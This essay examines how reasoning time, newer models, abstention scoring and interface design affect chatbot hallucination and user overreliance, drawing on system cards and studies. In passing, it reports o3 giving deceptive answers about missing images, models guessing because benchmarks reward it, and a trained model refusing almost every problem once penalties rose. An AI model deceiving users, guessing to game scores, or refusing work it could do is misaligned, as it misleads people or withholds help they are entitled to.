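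If the models left the remaining questions unanswered, o1 attempted 63 of every 100 questions and o3 attempted 92. The 29 extra attempts added a net 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. o3 was therefore guessing on questions that o1 would have left unanswered. Because o1 also reasons before it answers, the comparison shows that a newer reasoning model can hallucinate more, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes hallucination.

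A fairer test keeps the model fixed and varies how long it reasons. Zhao, Hooi and Ng of the National University of Singapore did this in 2025 with 12 reasoning models on two sets of knowledge-intensive questions. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and in many cases it increased hallucinations. When hallucinations fell, it was often because the model declined to answer, not because it recalled the fact. Longer reasoning also led some models to answer questions they had previously declined. Models still did better with reasoning than without it. For factual recall, the initial reasoning therefore seems to help more than further reasoning does, at least in the models of 2025.

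### GPT-5 with and without reasoning

For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tested the fast model and the reasoning model on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A grading model, also with web access, checked the answers for factual errors. People who then judged the claims independently agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch errors that people had missed.

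The card's text gives the results only as reductions relative to older models, but Playtech's *Noul ChatGPT-5 halucinează mai puțin decât versiunile anterioare* reports the underlying rates. The fast model made errors in 9.6% of its claims and the reasoning model in 4.5%, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. The reasoning model's rate was 65% lower than o3's, so o3's must have been about 13%, practically the same as that of GPT-4o, which did not reason. The long-reasoning model was therefore no more accurate per claim than the fast one in the older generation, but in the next generation the reasoning model's error rate was less than half the fast model's.

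OpenAI tested its reasoning models on prompts that call for long answers, such as biographies, and had o3 list the claims in each answer and check them online. GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not it could browse. Both models reason before answering, so extra thinking time is unlikely to explain a gap that size. The improvement probably came from training, since OpenAI says it focused on teaching the GPT-5 models to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when they rely on their own knowledge.

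In another test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images. o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, while GPT-5's reasoning model did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. o3 had enough time to detect that the images were missing, but its training had not rewarded it enough for reporting this.

The comparison within GPT-5 doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time either. The fast and reasoning versions were separate models with different training, so the fall from 9.6% to 4.5% is the combined effect of a different model and more computation.

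### More time or a newer model?

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model released in October 2026, come closer to separating the two because they cover two generations at two levels of reasoning effort. They come from an internal test that uses prompts chosen to provoke errors. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra* gives three of the four error rates. The fourth can be calculated from The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra*, which reports that the rate at maximum effort fell by 18 percentage points to 4.3%.

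| | Low effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.6% | about 22% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 16.7% | 4.3% |

Across the rows, more reasoning removed 58% of the older model's errors and 74% of the newer one's. Down the columns, switching to the newer model had a larger effect, removing 69% of the errors at low effort and 81% at maximum effort. GPT-6.1 Terra at low effort made fewer errors than its predecessor at maximum effort. A customer who had been paying for long reasoning to reduce errors could therefore have switched to the newer model at low effort and received faster, more accurate answers.

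"Low" may not mean the same number of tokens or seconds for both models. But OpenAI describes the newer one as quicker than its predecessors, so its lower error rate probably didn't come from slower answers.

These results seem much more favorable to reasoning than those of Zhao, Hooi and Ng. They come from models that are a year newer, which may be enough to explain the difference. The questions may also differ, since prompts that provoke errors do not necessarily test obscure facts. A model can correct a misread question or a faulty calculation by reasoning for longer, but it can't fill a gap in its knowledge that way.

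Other OpenAI models have improved at the fast end of the range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors, and the improvement was largest at very low latency and reasoning settings. This would be expected if better training let Astra get right in its first answer some of what earlier models had to work out in their notes.

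OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update to ChatGPT, covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested them on three sets of difficult prompts: typical fact-heavy conversations, conversations users had flagged for errors, and high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates were over 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the others.

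The flagged conversations may exaggerate progress. Users flagged them because an earlier model had made a mistake, and a new model that was no better overall would make some of its mistakes in other conversations. But Sol improved just as much on the other two sets, so this can't explain all of the improvement. The choice of predecessor is a bigger concern. In the July card, OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.5 Instant and found only slightly fewer errors on flagged conversations. Part of the 60% may therefore reflect how weak the earlier fast model was.

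There is less evidence from outside OpenAI. A November 2026 retest of 50 reported model behaviours found that invented references had almost vanished. This fault produced the court brief with six made-up cases, and two years before the retest it was among the most familiar faults of chatbots. The change spans several generations of models, so reasoning, search and better training may all have contributed. Google says its Gemini 4 Hydrogen is both faster and less prone to hallucination, but that is a claim about its own product.

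### What slowing down still buys

If fast answers keep improving, developers have to compare slow answers with the latest fast ones. On 1,000 of OpenAI's error-provoking prompts, moving from low to maximum effort would have avoided about 310 errors with GPT-5.6 Terra, but would avoid only about 120 with GPT-6.1 Terra. Maximum effort now removes a larger share of the errors, but there are far fewer to remove, so each avoided error requires more waiting unless wait times have also fallen.

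Extra thinking time helps even less on everyday questions. Suppose a fast model gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong and maximum effort removes three-quarters of those errors. Then fewer than 8 people in 1,000 get a better answer, but all 1,000 wait longer. The wait isn't worthwhile for a recipe or a film title, but it may be for a drug dose. The fall from 16.7% to 4.3% on hard prompts shows that extra time still helps a newer model.

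A smaller model can also nearly match a bigger one by reasoning longer. GPT-6.1 Terra's 4.3% at maximum effort is close to GPT-6 Astra's result, according to OpenAI, and each Terra token costs a tenth of what an Astra token did at launch. A developer with a small budget and patient users might therefore prefer a cheap model that reasons longer.

On long tasks, a better model may need less time because it makes fewer false starts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI also sells a fast mode that runs Astra at up to twice the speed for twice the price, so customers who want long reasoning can pay more to shorten the wait.

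The software around a model can matter more than the effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, when run at maximum effort with the ARC Prize Foundation's minimal software. It scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" when the software used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning between moves. Games differ from factual questions, but a chatbot that loses track of what it has already looked up could similarly waste thinking time.

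### Reading the published error rates

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reasoning effort used. For the August update, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, because the vast majority of use is at those settings, and its capability tests at maximum effort. In the Astra announcement, it reported each model's best score at any effort. Astra's 4.2% error rate on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark was therefore probably measured with plenty of time to reason. Someone who chose GPT-6.1 Terra for its 4.3% error rate and then ran it at low effort would see about four times as many errors on the same prompts.

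Measured error rates also depend on the prompts. OpenAI warns that its hallucination tests use deliberately difficult cases and don't show how often ChatGPT users encounter errors. Rates from different system cards are also hard to compare. For GPT-5's reasoning model, Playtech reports that 4.5% of claims were wrong in the first card, while Aigazine reports 1.1% in a later one. OpenAI had presumably changed the prompts or the grading.

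Length can distort scores too. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, longer answers have more chances to include something the graders reward, so a developer could mistake a wordier model for a more careful one. OpenAI corrects for this by subtracting points for answers over 2,000 characters. On the version for clinicians, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about 600 characters shorter, and it scored 60.5 after the adjustment.

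Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported in Fortune that OpenAI had altered several results in the Astra announcement since posting it on 3 September. According to TNW's account of her findings, the hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first archived copy, 2% by 5.20 that afternoon, and later 4.2% again. Later that month, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results in the system card because it had set up the tests wrongly. The adjusted score on HealthBench's version for clinicians is now 64.7, compared with 63.4 in the announcement.

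OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI also thought the score changes could be innocent, since scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested requiring companies to say what changed when they revise a score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves, and they pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions its hallucination benchmark contains.

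Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also found that Astra hallucinated less than its predecessor. The rate fell from 92% to 51% on the firm's AA-Omniscience benchmark, which counts hallucinations differently.

Variation of a few percentage points is about as large as a 4.2% error rate. It is too small to explain the fall from 53.6% to 16.7% between the two Terra models at low effort, but far larger than the gap between GPT-6.1 Terra's 4.3% and Astra's 4.2%. Those last two figures are therefore no reason to prefer either model.

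## Could the model say it does not know instead of computing more?

When a model lacks a fact and can't work it out by reasoning longer, the developer can pay for a search or let the model say it doesn't know. The second option is cheaper and faster, but a model that declines to answer too often is of little use.

### Why models guess

In September 2025, OpenAI released a paper by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang on why models guess instead of saying they don't know. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. The paper argues that pre-training produces some false statements even if the text contains none, and that post-training doesn't remove them all because the usual tests reward guessing.

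The argument about pre-training compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and his co-authors prove that

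share of false outputs ≥ 2 × share of test statements misjudged − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of false ones. Their ratio is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and the share of the training text those statements make up. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

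Suppose a model has no information about a fifth of all birthdays. It can only guess on those and gets half of them wrong, so it misjudges a tenth of the test, and by the formula its rate of false birthdays is about 20% or more. To estimate how many facts a model has missed, the paper uses a result from Alan Turing: the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It is unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong, because that appears many times, but Kalai's may appear once or not at all.

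Some errors have causes other than missing facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "two" or "three" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model spelled out the word and correctly answered "one".

A finished chatbot could avoid hallucinating despite the theorem. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be terrible at predicting text. Post-training could teach a model to abstain only when it doesn't know the answer, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses 10 September for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores.

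Kalai and his co-authors looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate replies to real users' questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, but 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a hallucination.

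### A penalty for wrong answers

The paper's remedy is to add an instruction to each test question: answer only if you are more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the target, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which contradicts its own formula.) If a model is 70% sure of the title of Kalai's dissertation, its expected score for answering is 0.4 points at t = 0.5, −0.2 at 0.75 and −2 at 0.9.

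Exams have long used negative marking, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in the past, the American SAT. The paper adds that tests should state the penalty in the question, and that the best-known benchmarks should adopt such penalties, since a few specialized hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others. The right penalty depends on how the model is used. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator.

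They also tried the instruction on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

On other kinds of questions, the instruction had almost no effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer and asked them to maximize their expected score on school arithmetic, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. Abstention stayed near zero even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100, at which point answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. The results may differ because a model may be able to detect that an obscure name is unfamiliar, while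 a chain of reasoning usually ends in a plausible answer even when a step is wrong. Either way, telling a model the penalty isn't enough if it hasn't been trained to act on that information.

### How AA-Omniscience keeps score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely followed benchmark, already penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions that only an expert is likely to be able to answer, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search, and they are told in the prompt that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. A grading model then sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heat content of coke made from coal, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

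The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully right, including partial answers and abstentions. The example below compares two imaginary models on 100 questions.

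| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate | 40 of 40, or 100% | 10 of 45, or 22% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 40% | 10% |

Model A is more accurate but does much worse on the other measures. If the two models have the same knowledge, A guessed on the 35 questions that B declined to answer, and got 5 right and 30 wrong. B is therefore the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a sixth of the credit for a right one.

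The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or an abstention, when it doesn't get a question right. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor had a rate of 92%, which means it gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions it didn't get right. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong, as some news reports on the Gemini 4 models did in November 2026.

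At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. A year earlier, before the benchmark dropped its easiest questions, the best of 36 models scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero.

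We can use the formulas to estimate how often each of the leaders was right or wrong. Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 37% or so. Fable got 68% right and about 22% wrong, which is about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon is the better choice, but someone who can easily check every answer might prefer Fable.

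A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. In June 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything. The net score has a similar weakness, because a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth in the first ranking. Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, but it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right, since it was not among the top three on net score.

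### Would abstention ruin a chatbot?

In *The Conversation*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that the 2025 paper's remedy would kill ChatGPT. He accepts that abstention makes sense where mistakes are very expensive, but objects to it for consumer chatbots on three premises.

1. If ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions, its users would soon abandon it.
2. A model has to estimate its uncertainty before it can decide whether to abstain, and this takes much more computation than guessing.
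3. Cheaper hardware won't remove the difference, because estimating uncertainty will still take more computation than guessing.

Xing calls the 30% a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis of the training data, but the figure is Xing's own extrapolation and does not appear in the paper. The closest figure in the paper is a hypothetical 20% of birthday facts that appear only once. That figure describes how often a pre-trained model would get birthdays wrong, and most questions to a chatbot are not about the birthdays of obscure people.

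How often a model would abstain in practice depends on what people ask. In the SimpleQA comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, but OpenAI had chosen those questions to be hard. If one in twenty of the questions people ask a chatbot were that hard, and the model answered all the others, it would abstain on 2.6% overall. A chatbot that can search would abstain less. Xing's number is more realistic for a small model under strict rules. When Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, applied demanding confidence thresholds to Qwen3-14B, even their best method left 69% of a set of trivia questions unanswered.

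There is little direct evidence on whether users would leave if a model said it did not know. Xing cites an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with displays that showed confident ones, even when the confident readings were wrong. That supports his worry, although someone glancing at a public display has less reason to care whether it is right than someone who has asked a model a question.

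How a model declines to answer also matters. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 experiment by Mingqian Zheng and co-workers, had 480 people judge chatbot replies to requests that a safety filter might block. Replies that gave general information but left out the risky details drew less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals. People may react differently to a chatbot that lacks an answer than to one that withholds it, but the result suggests that there are useful replies between a confident answer and a bare "I don't know".

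A model that is unsure of Kalai's birthday could say "sometime in autumn", which is true, or give its best guess and label it as a guess. Either answer gives the user some information, though how hedged answers affect what people believe is a separate question. Kalai and his co-authors propose that a model should give the most useful answer in which its confidence is at least t. Under that rule, it would often give a vaguer answer instead of giving no answer.

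### Does estimating uncertainty have to be expensive?

Xing's second premise is right about repeated sampling. Even a simpler check in the *Nature* paper, where the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree, takes three calls instead of one. But a probe of the model's hidden states takes almost no extra computation, and a model that has learned to abstain needs no separate check.

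OpenAI also argues that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when it gets a question in that language, but a model that knows some Māori has the harder job of working out whether it knows enough to answer.

The developer has to train the model to abstain in this way, and this training is hard to get right. One approach uses Kalai's scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination across several models and question sets.

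*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found the control much cruder. It trained a model on school arithmetic problems, with 1 point for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems and was right on about 70% of those it answered, so answering everything would average zero points at a penalty of about 2.3. The table shows how often the model abstained on new problems after 100 training steps.

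| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence at which answering pays | Problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| about 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| about 2.9 | 75% | about 6% |
| about 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more in both runs |

As the penalty rose, the model went from answering nearly everything to answering almost nothing. An ideal model would have increased its abstentions gradually, starting with the problems it found hardest. Under the highest penalty, this model declined every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

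The paper's title refers to a race between two effects of training. The model gets better at arithmetic, which makes answering more worthwhile, and each penalty makes it less inclined to answer. At a penalty of 2.9, its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, so it kept answering. At 9.4, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, well short of the required 90%, and it stopped answering before it could improve further. A developer who raises the penalty to make a model honest may therefore make it useless. Arithmetic is a hard case, though, because a model can learn to solve more problems during training, whereas it can't learn birthdays it has never seen.

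Terven and colleagues compared training the model itself with training a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. Training the model with reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains, but the separate component did better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence, it raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Out of 1,000 questions, users would get roughly 264 right answers instead of 156, and about 45 wrong ones in both cases. The model and its knowledge were unchanged, so the gain came from better choices about which answers to release. The researchers still consider reliable abstention across different sets of questions an unsolved problem.

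So the second premise holds for some methods and fails for others, and the methods that need little computation are not yet dependable. The third premise is true about ratios, because a check that takes ten times as much computation as an answer will still do so on a faster chip. But developers pay in dollars. At GPT-6 Luna's list prices, ten extra samples for each of a hundred million short questions would cost about $30,000 a day, which is a real expense but unlikely to kill ChatGPT.

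### Right answers that nobody sees

The stronger objection to abstention is that it loses correct answers. Suppose a well-calibrated model declines 100 questions on which it is 70% confident, because the developer has set the threshold at 75%. Users avoid 30 wrong answers but lose 70 right ones. Declining still scores better than answering, because the scoring rule counts each wrong answer as three times as bad as a right one is good. Someone who wants a film recommendation would not weigh errors that heavily.

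Real models withhold correct answers too. In the *Nature* study, the check that compares two answers reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, which means it blocked some correct answers. In the earlier comparison, the more cautious GPT-5 model got slightly fewer SimpleQA questions right than o4-mini by default. When Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule in the question, showing when a wrong guess would carry no penalty, the GPT-5 model got more right than o4-mini, so it had apparently been withholding some correct answers.

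Abstention also fails to prevent an error if the user then gets a wrong answer elsewhere. Benchmarks don't measure what users do after a model says "I don't know". Of those who ask when Kalai was born, some will look it up in a better source, some will give up, and others will ask a chatbot that guesses. In the example of Models A and B, B's 35 abstentions avoided 30 wrong answers. If 20 of those 35 users then asked Model A, about 17 of them would get a wrong answer. The benefit of abstaining therefore depends on how reliable the user's next source is, and it is smallest for people who have no reliable one. A reply that suggests a source, such as the library catalogue of Kalai's university, would help more than a bare refusal.

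The system can also act on the model's uncertainty before the user sees a reply. Jackson and colleagues suggest this use for models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which in 2025 answered only 16% of their questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of just 26%. Such a model can answer few of the questions, but it is fairly good at detecting when it can't. It could therefore be the first stage of a cascade, with a search or a stronger model taking over whenever it would otherwise abstain.

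## Do more accurate or slower answers reduce overreliance?

Some wrong answers will reach users whichever of these methods a developer uses. They do less harm if users catch them, but people have less reason to check a model that is seldom wrong. In the system card included in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI argued that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people who find a chatbot reliable on subjects they know come to trust it on subjects they don't. The remaining mistakes are also more convincing when accurate detail surrounds them.

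### Can a better model lead to more accepted errors?

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in aviation. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people three flight-simulation tasks at once, one of which was to watch an automatic system that monitored the engines. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They had no such difficulty when watching the system was their only task. Researchers call such lapses in monitoring "automation complacency". People who use chatbots usually have other work too, although checking an answer takes more effort than glancing at a gauge.

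Complacency can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If a share e of a model's answers are wrong and users catch a share c of the wrong ones, they accept errors in e × (1 − c) of all answers. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and users check a random 60% of answers and catch every error in those they check. They accept errors in 4% of answers. If a new model gets only 5% wrong but its users check only 10%, they accept errors in 4.5% of answers, slightly more than before, even though the model makes half as many mistakes.

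Over 1,000 answers, those users accept 45 errors instead of 40 but make 100 checks instead of 600. If each check takes two minutes, they save more than 16 hours.

Even users who stop checking altogether can't accept more errors than the model makes, which limits how much complacency can offset an improvement in accuracy. The table gives an example in which a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

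| Errors users caught before | Accepted errors before | Accepted errors if users now catch none | Errors users must still catch to be no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 5% | none |
| 40% | 6% | 5% | none |
| 60% | 4% | 5% | 20% |
| 80% | 2% | 5% | 60% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 80% |

When a model improves, users can end up accepting more errors only if they were already catching a larger share of errors than the improvement removes. GPT-6.1 Terra made 69% fewer errors than its predecessor at low effort on OpenAI's difficult prompts. Users could accept more errors after that change only if they had been catching more than 69% of the old ones. In a medical experiment described below, people who saw a chatbot's answers without any warning caught only about a third of its errors. For people like them, removing well over a third of the errors reduces the number they accept, even if they stop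 checking entirely.

Careful users have more to lose if greater accuracy makes them check less. A lawyer who used to catch 90% of a model's invented citations must still catch 80% after the error rate halves to avoid missing more than before, and boredom may make that hard. The formula also measures errors per answer rather than total harm. People who trust a model more may ask it more questions, or riskier ones, such as questions about drug doses instead of recipes.

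It also matters which answers people check. In the example with 5% errors, users who check 100 of 1,000 answers at random find about 5 of the 50 mistakes. If they instead check 100 answers that look doubtful and find 20 mistakes, they accept 30, fewer than the 40 they accepted from the old model. People can therefore check less often and still accept fewer errors, if they can tell which answers need checking.

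To find out which case holds, researchers would have to give similar groups of people assistants with different error rates, plant known errors in the answers, and follow the users for weeks. For each wrong answer, they would record whether the user suspected it, whether they checked it, and whether they used it anyway. The experiments on doubt and friction described below don't show which case holds, because each kept the AI's accuracy fixed, at 50% or 75%, and changed only how people received the answers.

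### Suspicion without checking

Blanchard and colleagues' distinction between skepticism, verification and reliance helps to show where errors get through. Suppose users suspect half of a model's wrong answers, check half of those they suspect, and reach the right conclusion in 80% of those checks. They catch 20% of the errors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) and rely on the rest. The share they catch would rise to 40% if a warning made them suspect every error, or if a source were quick enough to consult that they checked every answer they suspected.

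Some people seem to suspect an error but check it badly. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, nine people who relied heavily on a chatbot during a quiz paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. The researchers think these users sensed that something might be wrong but did not look for an outside source. Several heavily reliant participants said they had discussed disputed points with the chatbot, and one said it had convinced them. This is a weak check because a model can repeat the same falsehood however often the user asks.

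Other people routinely check answers. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), regular users described assuming that a chatbot's output was wrong until they had verified it elsewhere. One compared answers from several chatbots, which catches errors that differ between models but not errors they share. Checking uses up part of the time that the chatbot saves. Twenty-two participants stopped using it for particular tasks but kept using it for others, and participants pulled back even from tasks it could in principle have done.

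Such underreliance is harder to notice than overreliance, because a court brief that a chatbot could have improved usually shows no sign of the missed help. Any remedy that makes people more suspicious of a model's answers risks causing underreliance.

### Telling users that the model is unsure

The simplest remedy is for the model to express uncertainty. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. (This is a different Kim from the one who proposed the rewording test.) One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers based on real ones from Copilot, the chatbot in the Bing search engine, and half of these answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no expressions of uncertainty. For the other two, half of the answers began with one, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...")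 or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."), depending on the group. The researchers chose these answers at random, so the expressed uncertainty was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |
| AI without doubts | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubts | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
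| AI with impersonal doubts | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

Doubts the AI expressed in the first person significantly reduced agreement with its answers and raised accuracy, while the effects of impersonal doubts were too small to be statistically significant. People did best without AI, unsurprisingly, since the AI was wrong half the time. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw its answers without doubts were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for those without AI. On the questions it got right, the AI raised accuracy from 78% to 89%.

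In the first-person group, people's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI expressed doubt about a wrong answer, but fell from 92.2% to 89.2% when it expressed doubt about a right one. The benefit outweighed the harm because the AI was wrong so often. If the two effects stayed the same for a better model, expressing doubt at random would do more harm than good once the model was right more than about 74% of the time.

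Even if a developer uses a fairly good error detector to choose which answers express doubt, the doubts might cause more mistakes than they prevent. The threshold in the earlier example flags 62% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If a model is right 95% of the time, that threshold would flag 31 wrong answers and 190 right ones in every 1,000. With the effects that Kim and colleagues measured, the doubts would prevent about three mistakes and cause about six. The estimates behind this calculation are uncertain, and people may respond differently to a model that seldom expresses doubt. Still, a more accurate model needs a more selective warning, because otherwise most of the answers it flags will be right.

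People in the first-person group also reported searching the internet more often when the AI expressed doubt (34% of questions) than when it didn't (23%). Such self-reports may be unreliable. Across the three groups with AI, people said they based 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35% of questions. One participant assumed the AI was right whenever the title of a link agreed with it.

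The strength of the wording makes a large difference. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), nobody relied on an answer introduced with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 52% did after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% did after "I am certain it's". People in the medical experiment were much less sensitive to wording. They still agreed with 73% of the answers that expressed doubt in the first person, perhaps because a paragraph of explanation and several links followed. If a few words can make people discard an answer, then using those words too often will lead people to discard many correct answers.

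Developers can also display confidence as a number or a color. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a confidence bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a confidence score for each reasoning step, or red shading behind the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability.

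Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, which a warning should not do. The bar and the diagram left agreement about the same but made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did fewer internet searches and opened fewer of the links, so they seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately used ordinary confidence scores, which are often too high for wrong answers, so better scores might have helped more. But developers can't assume that adding today's scores to a chatbot will make anyone more careful.

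### Making users think first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analyzed the choices of 199 people whose task was to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it overlooked the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. The researchers tested two simple designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, one of which added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. They compared these with three "cognitive forcing" designs.

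- People made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but it was 49% among people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that a 30-second wait works better than a click that takes a second.

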